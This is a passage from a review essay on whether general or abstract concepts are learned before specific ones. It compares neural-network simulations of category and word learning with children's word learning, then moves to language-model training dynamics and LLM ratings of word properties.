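Whether general knowledge comes early also depends on what the learner can perceive. In the main simulation, each part of a system had a visible feature that showed whether it was an intervention. Learning became extremely slow when the researchers removed this clue, but it was almost as fast as before when they supplied clues that identified only half of the interventions. For a child, such a clue might be the feeling of having done something herself. Goodman and colleagues conclude that evolution may not have needed to provide a concept of cause if it provided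 a few such clues and a powerful way of learning.

These results weaken the common argument that general knowledge is innate if a baby has it before the corresponding specific knowledge, because she may have learned the general knowledge faster. Faster learning could explain general knowledge in nine-month-olds, who have seen thousands of objects. It is a less plausible explanation for the newborns who matched sounds with shapes, since some of them were only a few hours old.

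The researchers wrote the laws from which the simulated learner built its theories, and these included the correct ones. The simulation therefore shows how quickly a learner could choose the right theory from a list, but not how a child could think of it. The learner also evaluated every theory and every arrangement of causes, which no child could do.

### Animals and plants before canaries and salmon

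The learners in these simulations already knew which marbles came from which bag, or which events belonged to which system. Mandler's work with infants raised the separate question of whether a learner separates broad categories before narrow ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved that a very simple neural network does this under certain conditions.

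The network receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and has to produce the item's properties. It has a middle layer between the input and the output, so the signal passes through two sets of adjustable connections. These start very weak and random. After each item, the training procedure adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. The network is linear, so it only multiplies and adds.

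Saxe and colleagues used four items and seven properties in one simulation. Some of the property names here were added for illustration. A 1 means that the item has the property.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
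| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between items, such as animals against plants, with the properties that go with it. The pattern's singular value measures its strength across the whole table.

Because this table is so symmetrical, one can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. The canary shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For the contrast between animals and plants, the canary's own three properties and the two it shares with the salmon are added, and the one it shares with each plant is subtracted. This gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the singular value is the square root, √3. For the pattern that all four items have in common, all the counts are positive, so the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the singular value is √7. The singular value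 is √(3 − 2) = 1 for canary against salmon, and also 1 for oak against rose.

Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns a pattern with singular value *s* in a time of about

(τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the adjustments, and ε is the pattern's very small initial strength. The logarithm changes little from one pattern to another, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. The next table gives the times for ε = 0.0001, in units of τ, along with those for a shallow network, which has no middle layer.

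| Pattern | Singular value | Network with a middle layer | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The network with a middle layer separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. The shallow network learns all the patterns at nearly the same time, although it can represent the same information.

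The difference arises because the two sets of connections multiply each other's effects. While one set is weak, changes to the other have little effect on the output, so learning starts very slowly and then speeds up. A pattern grows somewhat like money earning compound interest, with its singular value as the interest rate, so a modest difference in singular value can greatly change how long the pattern takes to learn. Growth doesn't compound in the shallow network. A stronger pattern still grows faster than a weaker one, but it must grow proportionately larger, so both take about the same time to learn.

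### Mistakes along the way

The theory also predicts that the network will make a kind of mistake that a shallow network never makes. When the network has learned what all four items share and how animals differ from plants, but not yet how the canary differs from the salmon, it gives both animals the same value for every property. Since only one of them flies, the network's output for "flies" is about one half for both, although no example paired salmon with flying. Once the network learns how the two animals differ, the value rises to 1 for the canary and falls to 0 for the salmon.

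Children, too, sometimes believe things that nobody could have shown them, such as that worms have bones. The infants in Mandler and McDonough's experiments who offered a bone to a toy fish may have made a similar error. Saxe and colleagues also show that a network at this stage extends a new fact about one animal to all animals, but later only to similar ones. Children's inferences often narrow with age in the same way.

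The order in which the network learns categories depends on how the items resemble one another, so general categories do not always come first. With the same symmetrical arrangement of four items, the network would separate the canary from the salmon first only if the two animals shared fewer properties with each other than with the plants, which would be odd for animals. But Saxe and colleagues describe larger collections in which the network learns the middle or the most specific level first, because the categories at that level contrast especially strongly.

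This matters for the finding that children often say "dog" before "animal". Part of the reason may be how often adults use each name, but Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that people often learn middle-level categories first even when experiments use artificial categories and carefully control frequency. Their mathematics can accommodate this result, but counting it as a success requires first checking how the items in each experiment resemble one another.

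More complex networks learn in a similar order. In earlier simulations by Rogers and McClelland, a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the mathematics to a simplified model that predicts the next word.

Saxe and colleagues' network starts with much of perception already done. It receives "canary" as a ready-made identity, so it never has to recognise the same bird from the front and from the side, which Harnad considers the basic act of abstraction. It also receives properties already separated into "moves" and "flies". So the theory explains the order in which a learner could group things it can already recognise, but not how it came to recognise them.

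### How a word can hold unlike things together

Dobler and colleagues simulated the delay in learning abstract words, using networks modelled on the brain. Each network has twelve areas that represent parts of the brain involved in seeing, moving the hand, hearing and speaking, and the connections between them follow known nerve tracts. Learning is Hebbian, meaning connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together and can weaken otherwise.

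Each concept has three instances. To present an instance, the researchers activate twelve neurons in a visual area and twelve in an area for hand movements. Half of these neurons belong only to that instance, and the other half are shared with other instances of the same concept. Each shared neuron belongs to all three instances if the concept is concrete, such as "hammer", but to only two if it is abstract, such as "beauty". Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2021), in *Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks*, had used a similar design with sets of three instances.

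Dobler and colleagues explain the abstract pattern with three beautiful things:

| Feature | Eye of a loved one | Sunset | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| round | yes | yes | no |
| human | yes | no | yes |
| moving | no | yes | yes |

Any two of these things share a feature, but no feature in the table belongs to all three. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about games, some of which need a partner, while others need luck or physical skill.

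The researchers used ten concrete and ten abstract concepts. They presented concrete and abstract words equally often, used the same sound patterns for both, and always had an instance present when a word was being linked to its concept, so differences in frequency, word length or the chance of hearing the word at the right moment could not cause a delay. They counted a word as learned in a network if its sound activated at least 30 per cent of the neurons that represented the concept. A word's age of acquisition was the trial at which at least half of the networks had learned it.

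In one experiment, the networks received words and instances together from the beginning. In the other, the networks first received words and instances separately, like a child who has handled hammers and heard the word "hammer" but has not connected the two. The trial counts in the table below start when words and instances first appeared together.

| Experiment | Concrete words | Abstract words |
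|---|---|---|
| Words and instances together from the start | 41.0 trials | 51.4 trials |
| Instances and words separately at first | 8.2 trials | 55.6 trials |

The simulated learners learned abstract words later than concrete ones in both experiments. Earlier experience with the instances made concrete words much faster to learn but did not help with abstract ones (the small difference between 51.4 and 55.6 could be due to chance).

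The difference came from what the networks had learned without words. After enough examples of hammers, they had a group of neurons that responded to every hammer and kept one another active for some time, so learning the word only required attaching a label. For beautiful things, most of the neurons that developed responded to just one or two instances, and the activity soon died away. Training without words for 10,000 trials, five times as long as usual, did not close the gap.

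Adding the word changed this. Without it, "round" occurs with "moving" in only one of the three instances, the sunset, so their connection stays weak. But "round", "moving" and "human" each occur with the word "beautiful" in two of the three instances, so all three features become connected to the word, and through it to one another. When the network later receives a dance along with the word, neurons for roundness can also become active, even though the dance isn't round. Eventually the network has neurons that respond to all three instances, as it does for hammers. Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2023), in *Influence of language on perception and concept formation*, had also simulated concept learning with and without verbal labels, and Dobler and colleagues describe similar benefits of words there.

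This partly answers Fodor's doubt that all cases of goodness have anything in common, since one thing they may share is that people call them good. It explains how a learner could group the cases together, but not why people began to call such different things by one name.

### The size of the delay

Dobler and colleagues compare the delay in their networks with the roughly 30 per cent delay they estimated for people. But they seem to have calculated the two percentages differently. The human figures match the difference between the concrete and abstract values divided by the age for concrete words, while the network figures match the difference divided by the average of the two values.

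| Comparison | Reported delay | Divided by the concrete value | Divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' checklists | 30.5% | 30.5% | about 27% |
| Adults' estimates | 32.0% | 32.0% | about 27% |
| Networks, together from the start | 22.5% | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Networks, separately at first | 148.6% | 578% | 148.6% |

When the human and network delays are calculated the same way, the delay in the first network experiment is a little closer to the human one than the paper suggests. In the other experiment, the network's delay is many times larger than the human one by either calculation.

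The researchers respond that human ages count from birth and so include the time before a child connects words with things. They estimate that if the networks had switched to combined training after 150 trials, when their responses to the instances had become stable, the totals would have been 155 trials for concrete words and 210 for abstract ones. They report this as a difference of 30.14 per cent, again dividing by the average, whereas dividing by the concrete value gives 35 per cent.

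This estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of 150 trials, but the researchers did not run that shorter version. They gave the networks 2,000 trials of separate training. If those count, the totals are about 2,008 and 2,056, and the delay is only 2.4 per cent. The simulations therefore support the claim that abstract words come later, but not that the delay is proportionally the same as in people.

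A more basic difficulty is that the networks could perceive everything there was to know about each instance of an abstract concept, because every feature was a pattern of activity in a visual or a motor area. These concepts were abstract in that their instances had little in common, as with fruits, which look very unlike one another but are easy to see. Dobler and colleagues accept that shared features can't capture every kind of abstract concept. Their account seems promising for "beautiful" and perhaps for "justice", but it does little to explain "seven".

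It also predicts that if experience before words helps only with concrete words, deaf children who start to sign late will learn concrete signs especially quickly. They should therefore know fewer abstract signs than children with equally large vocabularies who have signed from birth. Campbell and colleagues found no such difference among signing children, although their checklist included few abstract words.

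### Why these results are compatible

A single child could learn in all three of these orders, because the simulations concern different things. The marble simulations concern instance and class, and she might expect things called "zups" to share a shape before she has seen more than one zup. Saxe and colleagues' network concerns specific and general categories, and she might tell animals from plants before she can tell canaries from salmon. Dobler and colleagues' networks concern how much the instances of a concept have in common, and she might learn "hammer" before "beautiful".

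In all of these simulations, a learner picks up a regularity sooner when more of its experience supports it. Every bag provides evidence about bags in general. All four items help to separate animals from plants, but only two help to separate the canary from the salmon. Every hammer activates a shared set of neurons, but no feature is common to all beautiful things. "Animal" and "beautiful" are both very general, but the animals in Saxe and colleagues' table all move, which makes the category easy to find. So a concept is not learned late just because it is general or abstract.

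None of these learners had abstract concepts without data. Kemp and colleagues' learner had an expectation about bags in general before the first marble, but only because the researchers had chosen its starting probabilities. They also had it track colour and told it which bag each marble came from. Saxe and colleagues' network had no useful knowledge of animals or plants before training, and Dobler and colleagues' networks needed repeated examples even for "hammer". The general knowledge in these simulations came early because the learners could learn it from a few examples of many different things.

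## The order in which language models learn

A language model has to learn from text alone which words behave alike, unlike the simulated learner that was given "canary" with a list of properties. Researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and give each copy the same test, which shows the order of learning in more detail than any record of a child's learning. They have used these copies to compare the learning of words for perceptible and imperceptible things, and of single words and the classes they belong to.

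### When a model has learned a word

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, studied 611 of the 651 words on the checklist that American parents fill in, leaving out the 40 that their models would have split into fragments. They trained four small models, with 37 to 109 million adjustable values each, on books and Wikipedia. Two of the models, including a version of GPT-2 (a predecessor of GPT-4), predicted each word from the words before it. The other two filled in a missing word from the text on both sides. The training text contained 852 million words and fragments, whereas a child hears about 19 million words in the first four years.

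At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured each model's average surprisal at a word in up to 512 passages kept out of the training text. An untrained model gives everything in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, which here meant a surprisal of 14.9. They counted a word as learned when surprisal had fallen halfway from this chance level to the lowest level the model reached for that word. For example, one model's lowest surprisal for the word "for" was 4.4, so the halfway point was (14.9 + 4.4)/2 = 9.65.

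That standard is easy to meet for a common word. A surprisal of 9.65 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800, and "for" makes up nearly one in every hundred words of ordinary English, so a model that had learned only the frequency of "for" would pass. Chang and Bergen found that their models went through such a stage. Early in training, the models' predictions came close to the overall frequency of each word, and then to the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring words. The models made much use of the wider context only later. "Lollipop" is so rare that learning its frequency made one model's predictions of the word worse than chance at first.

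The halfway criterion therefore gives common words a head start. But the exact cutoff does not seem to matter much, because nearly all the effects kept the same direction when Chang and Bergen set it anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the way.

### Frequency in models, concreteness in children

Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned words, and about 1 per cent for children, using frequencies in speech addressed to them. Chang and Bergen then considered five properties together, so each effect in the table is adjusted for the other four.

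| Property | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Learned later in three of the four | Learned later |
| More letters | Learned earlier | Learned later |
| More concrete | No detectable effect | Learned earlier |
| Noun | Later than verbs and adjectives in the two models that read only forwards, no difference in the others | Earlier than verbs and adjectives |

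The models learned longer words earlier, which is odd because they received each word as a single item, with no information about its spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words are harder to predict because they tend to have more meanings.

The models and the children learned very different words first and last. All four models learned "a", "and", "of" and "the" among their first words, and "giraffe", "kitty", "popsicle" and "zebra" among their last. Children's first words included "ball", "daddy", "no" and "woof", and their last included "if", "which" and "would". "Yum" was among the first words for children and among the last for the models.

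The figure of 1 per cent understates how much frequency matters for children. Children learn function words late even though these are very common, which hides the fact that they tend to learn common words earlier within each word class. The frequencies are also less accurate for children, because Chang and Bergen counted words in the text their models were trained on but used recordings of other families for the children. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, show how much families differ. They trained small models on transcripts from the homes of 16 children, and every child's models predicted speech from that home better than speech from the others. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words that were not in the model's training data, which made up only 6 per cent of the test. Better frequency counts would probably raise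 the 1 per cent somewhat, but not to 90 per cent.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on limited amounts of text. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), its official tests for 2026 include a score, based on Chang and Bergen's method, for how closely a model's learning curves match children's. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes an optional test that converts a model's average surprisals into predicted ages in months. This test doesn't measure the order of learning, because a word the model finally predicts well is not always one it learned early. After accounting for frequency, Chang and Bergen found only moderate correlations, between 0.22 and 0.46, between how well a model finally predicted a word and how early it learned it.

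### Other ways to measure word knowledge

Chang and Bergen tested a model only in places where the word occurs. A model that gave "ball" a probability of one half everywhere would have a surprisal of 1 bit and would seem to have learned the word extremely well, even though its predictions ignored context. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore also tested places where a different word occurs. A model that has learned "ball" should give it a much higher probability after "the child threw the" than after "the child drank the".

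Ficarra and colleagues compared nine measures, each combining one of three sets of contexts with one of three standards. The contexts were those where the word occurs, those where it does not, and both together. The first standard was plain surprisal in real text. The second gave more weight to contexts that the model itself associated with the word. The third was the distance between the model's probabilities and those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model that stood in for a competent user of English. Some of these measures rise and fall during training, so they have no halfway point that could mark when a word is learned. The researchers instead counted a word as learned when its score stopped changing much.

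Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on three collections of text: about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and film subtitles, a mixed collection of 100 million words, and 29 million words and fragments of speech to children. With all three collections, none of the nine measures put words in an order much like the one in which children learn them. The correlations were all between -0.31 and 0.31.

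For some of the measures, this failure to match children's order is not very informative. The same five properties of words explained less than 9 per cent of the variation in three of the nine measures, and most of the measures agreed poorly with one another. They may capture subtle kinds of knowledge, as Ficarra and colleagues suggest, but they may also be mostly noise, which would not match children's order either. Measures that gave regular results and still did not match are better evidence. Surprisal in the correct contexts is one of these. The next table compares it with the records of children for 262 words, using the models trained on the largest collection.

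| Properties used to predict when words are learned | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 0.4% | 61.4% |
| Concreteness alone | 26% | 29.8% |
| Word class alone | 20% | 30.4% |
| All five except frequency | 36.3% | 39.2% |
| All five | 41.7% | 61.6% |

Concreteness seems to matter about equally in the two columns, but children learned concrete words earlier and the models learned them later. In the models, this is almost entirely an effect of frequency, since abstract words on the checklist tend to be more common. Once frequency is known, the other four properties together add only 0.2 percentage points. For children, frequency adds about five points to the other four properties, and concreteness is the best single predictor.

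### What the difference rules out

Chang and Bergen's language models, which learned only from sentences, did not learn concrete words early once frequency was accounted for. Chang and Bergen conclude that children's preference for concrete words cannot come from those words appearing in sentences that are easier to learn from. If it did, perhaps because "ball" occurs in a few predictable phrases while "if" turns up everywhere, the models should have learned concrete words early too.

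This seems right for the kind of text they used, but their models were trained on novels and encyclopedia articles, and "ball" might occur in easier contexts when a parent is talking to a toddler. Ficarra and colleagues largely answer this objection, because the models they trained on speech to children did not learn in a childlike order either. Those models had the least text, however, so the comparison between collections does not isolate the effect of the kind of text. Even with better text, a language model might also be unable to use some clue in the sentences that children do use.

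Chang and Bergen think the contrast shows the importance of sensorimotor experience, along with social and cognitive factors. The contrast is compatible with that view, but it isn't evidence that seeing and touching matter more than the other factors. Ficarra and colleagues point out that children go through a stage of saying one word at a time, which no language model does. A child at this stage can communicate more with "ball" than with "of", even if she understands both, so part of the concreteness effect may come from which words are useful on their own.

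Adding images to a model's training tests the role of perception more directly. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) reports that a model trained on images and text predicted concrete words better than a text-only model did, and gained more on concrete words than on abstract ones. Earlier work by Zhuang and colleagues, which the paper describes, found the same contrast. It also found that images did little to improve how models relate verbs to one another, probably because still pictures show little of an action. So sight can give a learner an advantage that is specific to concrete words. It has not yet been shown that this advantage is large enough to outweigh the effect of word frequency, so that a model learns "kitty" before "of".

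None of these studies compares "apple" with "justice", because the least concrete words on the checklist are mostly function words. If frequency determines the order in which text-only models learn words, they will learn "justice" before "apple" whenever "justice" appears more often in their training text, which is quite likely in encyclopedias and news. By Chang and Bergen's criterion, a model without senses would then have learned a word for something imperceptible before a word for something perceptible, but this would not show that it had a concept of justice.

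### Whether each new word gets easier

Children and models also differ in how quickly they learn later words compared with earlier ones. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed repeated checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to her age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counts the same, κ is 1, and a child who is 10 per cent older has odds 10 per cent higher. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, being 10 per cent older multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (1.1^10.6).

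Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard. For the models, κ was close to 1, both when a single model was followed through training and when separate models were each trained on more text than the last.

Part of the difference could come from children learning to learn, as Kemp and colleagues' simulated learner did with its bags of marbles. But Frank also mentions that children's memory and speed of recognising words improve over the same years, while a language model does not mature. Children also become more talkative, which would make them seem to learn faster on a checklist of words they say. His result fits the idea that general knowledge helps children more than it helps small language models, but it does not show that this causes the difference, or when a model first acquires any knowledge of classes.

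### Verb classes and single verbs

Linguists disagree about whether children begin with general patterns of grammar or with single words. Supporters of general patterns point to errors such as "you can't happy me", in which a child uses a word in a pattern she can't have heard it in. Their opponents, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, think children store many examples and find the pattern later. They point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with.

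Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which of these descriptions fits GPT-2 small, using about 450 copies of the model saved during a training run of 400,000 steps. They chose verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun after it. "Give", "sell" and 33 similar verbs take a recipient after "to", as in giving burritos to the public, while "go", "walk" and 34 other verbs of motion take a place, as in going to the airport. After "with", verbs such as "speak" and "meet" take the other party, and verbs such as "spray" and "load" take a substance. The researchers cut real sentences off just before the noun and recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible next word. They then averaged over sentences to get one set of probabilities for each verb.

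To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. For probabilities *P* and *Q*, it is

H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If *P* and *Q* are identical, averaging them changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If they differ, the entropy of their average is higher than the mean of their entropies, and the divergence can rise to about 0.69 (with natural logarithms).

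As an invented example, suppose only two nouns are possible. After "give ... to the", a trained model gives "family" a probability of 0.8 and "airport" 0.2. After "sell", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and after "go" they are 0.2 and 0.8. The entropies are 0.50 each for "give" and "go" and 0.67 for "sell". The average of "give" and "go" is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69, so their divergence is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. For "give" and "sell" it is only 0.02, and these two verbs are much closer to each other than either is to "go".

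Jian and Manning dated the start of class knowledge to the point in training when verbs were reliably closer to members of their own class than to members of the other class. They dated the start of knowledge of single verbs to the point when verbs within a class began to differ from one another. For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, the difference between classes appeared about 50 training steps before the differences within a class. For the other pair of classes, the two appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class kept growing apart until the end of training.

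For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that only counts which words occur near each verb. In this learner, the verbs of giving first became less alike, because each happened to occur near different words, and they formed a class only after much more text. They took this as evidence that the order in which GPT-2 learns does not simply follow from the text, and concluded that the model has a bias towards abstraction.

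A second experiment gave a similar result for other grammatical patterns. GPT-2 learned which verbs need an object within the first 100 steps, the verb classes after 100 steps and relative clauses after 1,000. Each pattern appeared for a group of verbs as soon as it appeared for any verb in the group. But the model typically learned relative clauses with verbs like "speak" at around step 950 and with verbs like "give" at around step 1,900. So even if it learned classes before single verbs, it learned a narrower pattern before a broader one.

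"Abstraction" in these experiments refers to grammatical classes, so the result concerns classes and their instances, as the experiment with infants and boxes did. "Give" and "go" both name visible actions, and learning that they take different nouns has no bearing on whether a learner can acquire "justice" before "apple".

### Memorisers that seem to abstract

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) argue that the order Jian and Manning found is not evidence of abstraction. They simulated learners that only memorise and have no knowledge of verb classes. Such a learner estimates which nouns follow "give" only from what it has seen after "give", so nothing it learns about "sell" can affect the estimate. Houghton and Kapatsinski kept Jian and Manning's two class sizes, used 1,000 possible nouns, and gave each verb its own true probabilities for those nouns, with more overlap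 between verbs of the same class.

One simulated learner starts with equal probabilities for every noun and moves smoothly towards the true probabilities. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran it 5,400 times, varying how much the verbs had in common and how uneven their preferences were. In 85 per cent of the runs, the class difference appeared before the differences between individual verbs.

This happens because only the test for single verbs has a fixed threshold. The learner passes the test for classes when verbs are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. It passes the test for single verbs only when the average divergence within a class exceeds 0.01, the threshold Houghton and Kapatsinski set. The invented verbs from before show the effect when the learner has moved one tenth of the way from equal probabilities to its final ones.

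| Pair | Divergence at one tenth | Final divergence |
|---|---|---|
| give and sell (same class) | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| sell and go | 0.0008 | 0.086 |
| give and go | 0.0018 | 0.193 |

One tenth of the way through training, "sell" is already four times as far from "go" as from "give", so the relative test would detect the classes if it had enough verbs. "Give" and "sell" also differ by then, in the expected proportion, but the difference doesn't pass 0.01 until about two thirds of the way through. The model learns about classes and single verbs at the same rate throughout, and one seems to come first only because of how they are tested.

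Jian and Manning state a threshold of 0.01 only for their second experiment, so the imitation of the first is not exact. But anyone looking for the point where a curve leaves zero has to see it rise by some amount, so the problem would remain with a smaller threshold.

The other simulated learner sees one noun at a time and can be more or less easily swayed by it. It estimates the probability of a noun after a verb as

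(count + *k*) / (*n* + 1,000*k*),

where *n* is the number of nouns it has seen after that verb. It behaves as if it had already seen each of the 1,000 nouns *k* times, much like the imaginary marbles in Kemp and colleagues' model. If *k* is 0.001, a single sighting of "family" after "give" raises the probability of "family" to about one half. If *k* is 1, it rises only to 0.2 per cent.

| *k* | Class difference first | Differences between single verbs first |
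|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

In the remaining runs, the two appeared together or one of them never appeared. When *k* is small, two verbs look very different once the learner has seen a different noun after each. When *k* is large, these chance differences matter little, and the regular difference between the classes appears first. The same memoriser can therefore learn in either of the orders proposed for children. When some verbs were much more common than others, as in real text, the order reversed only when *k* reached about 3 to 5.

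The 85 per cent figure describes the settings Houghton and Kapatsinski chose to try, and real verbs may resemble some of them more than others. With weak classes and very uneven preferences, the smooth learner usually showed the opposite order or no clear one. The simulations also don't fully explain why Jian and Manning's counting learner went the other way. It used a *k* of 0.5, where the simulated memorisers were evenly divided, but it learned from real text and had a different vocabulary. These are reasons to be careful with the numbers, but the objection holds if even one plausible memoriser produces the order, and Houghton and Kapatsinski found many that do.

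They do not claim that GPT-2 only memorises. It uses most of the same adjustable values for all its verbs, so what it learns from "sell" can change what it predicts after "give". They doubt, however, that knowledge of a verb is separate from knowledge of its class. Part of knowing "give" is knowing which nouns follow it, and many of those nouns also follow "sell". If so, the question of which kind of knowledge comes first may have no definite answer.

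A clearer test would check whether a model applies what it has learned about one verb to another. Researchers could remove from the training text every sentence in which "grant" is followed by "to the family", leave enough other sentences to show that "grant" is a verb of giving, and see whether the model still predicts "family" there. A model that had only memorised which words follow each verb would not. Jian and Manning cite studies in which fully trained models did extend patterns across classes of words, so there is little doubt that models can do this. Repeating such a test on copies saved early in training would show when the ability begins.

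### Larger models

Most of these results come from models that are much smaller than current large models and were trained on far less text. Feng and Frank put the training text of many current large models at 10¹² to 10¹³ words, at least a thousand times as much as Chang and Bergen used. The large models may not learn in the same order as the small ones.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 339 copies saved during the training of two intermediate-sized models, with 7 and 12 billion adjustable values. Each model stores a word as a long list of numbers, which changes during training. Papadimitriou and Prince checked how well the distances between these lists matched both people's judgements of which words are similar in meaning and grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Both matches were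 closest after about 15 per cent of training. The lists for common words and function words settled soonest, while those for rare words kept traces of their random starting values to the end.

So frequency still strongly influences the order of learning in models about a hundred times the size of Chang and Bergen's, though Papadimitriou and Prince did not look at concreteness. Broad categories of meaning and grammar were also in place while many single words were still changing. This resembles the order that Jian and Manning reported, but a similar objection applies, because a word can match a broad category once its distances to other words are ranked roughly correctly, long before its own list of numbers stops changing.

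In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) invented names for concrete concepts such as "dog" and abstract ones such as "love". They then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, which had already finished their main training, on facts about these concepts. The models learned which categories the concepts belong to much more easily if they had first learned what the things are like and what they can do. Learning the categories first helped considerably less with learning these features. This is closer to Locke's order, in which a learner needs the features of things before she can group them, than to Hayek's.

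Learning similar concepts together did not help either. When the largest model learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 78 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when the other concepts were unrelated. If the model had learned what the similar concepts share, each of them should have been easier to learn. But these models had already learned a great deal about real dogs and real love, so the experiment shows how a trained model learns new names for familiar concepts. The order may be different in a model trained from scratch.

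## What trained language models know about concrete and abstract words

Researchers can ask a trained language model the same kinds of questions they ask people, such as how pleasant a flower is or what "justice" brings to mind, and compare its answers with human ones. These tests show what a learner can pick up about words from text, and whether text is a better source for abstract words than for concrete ones. They can't settle whether the words mean anything to the model, which Harnad denies and Chalmers thinks possible.

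### Rating words on scales

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four models to rate thousands of English words on 18 scales. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Seven of the scales came from the Glasgow Norms, in which 829 people rated 5,553 words for properties such as pleasantness, excitement, size and concreteness. The other eleven, six for the senses and five for movement, came from the Lancaster Norms. For these, the researchers used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms.

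The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as the people. When they asked a model how much it experienced things through its senses or movements, it kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for action with the hand and arm, but at only 0.64 for excitement, which has no obvious connection to the senses. People agree with one another more on some scales than on others, so these figures are hard to interpret without a human benchmark. To provide one, Xu and colleagues compared individual people with one another and with single runs of each model. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one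 another.

| Model | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best on the non-sensory scales, worse on the senses and worst on movement. This pattern was less clear when the researchers treated each word's ratings as a profile and checked whether the same words had similar profiles for models and people. By this measure, the two OpenAI models were almost as close to people on the senses as on the non-sensory scales, but much further away on movement. The Google models were about equally poor on both.

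Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' weakness on movement. Writers may rarely describe movements, since someone who mentions picking up a cup doesn't usually say what her fingers did. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) still consider such models useful for separating the contributions of language and the senses, which is hard to do in people because they have both.

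The four models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later models have largely closed the gap in sensory ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. Some of the correlations with people's ratings are below.

| Model | Five sensory scales | Self-motion | Emotion, morality and thought | All 14 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
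| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (text and images) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

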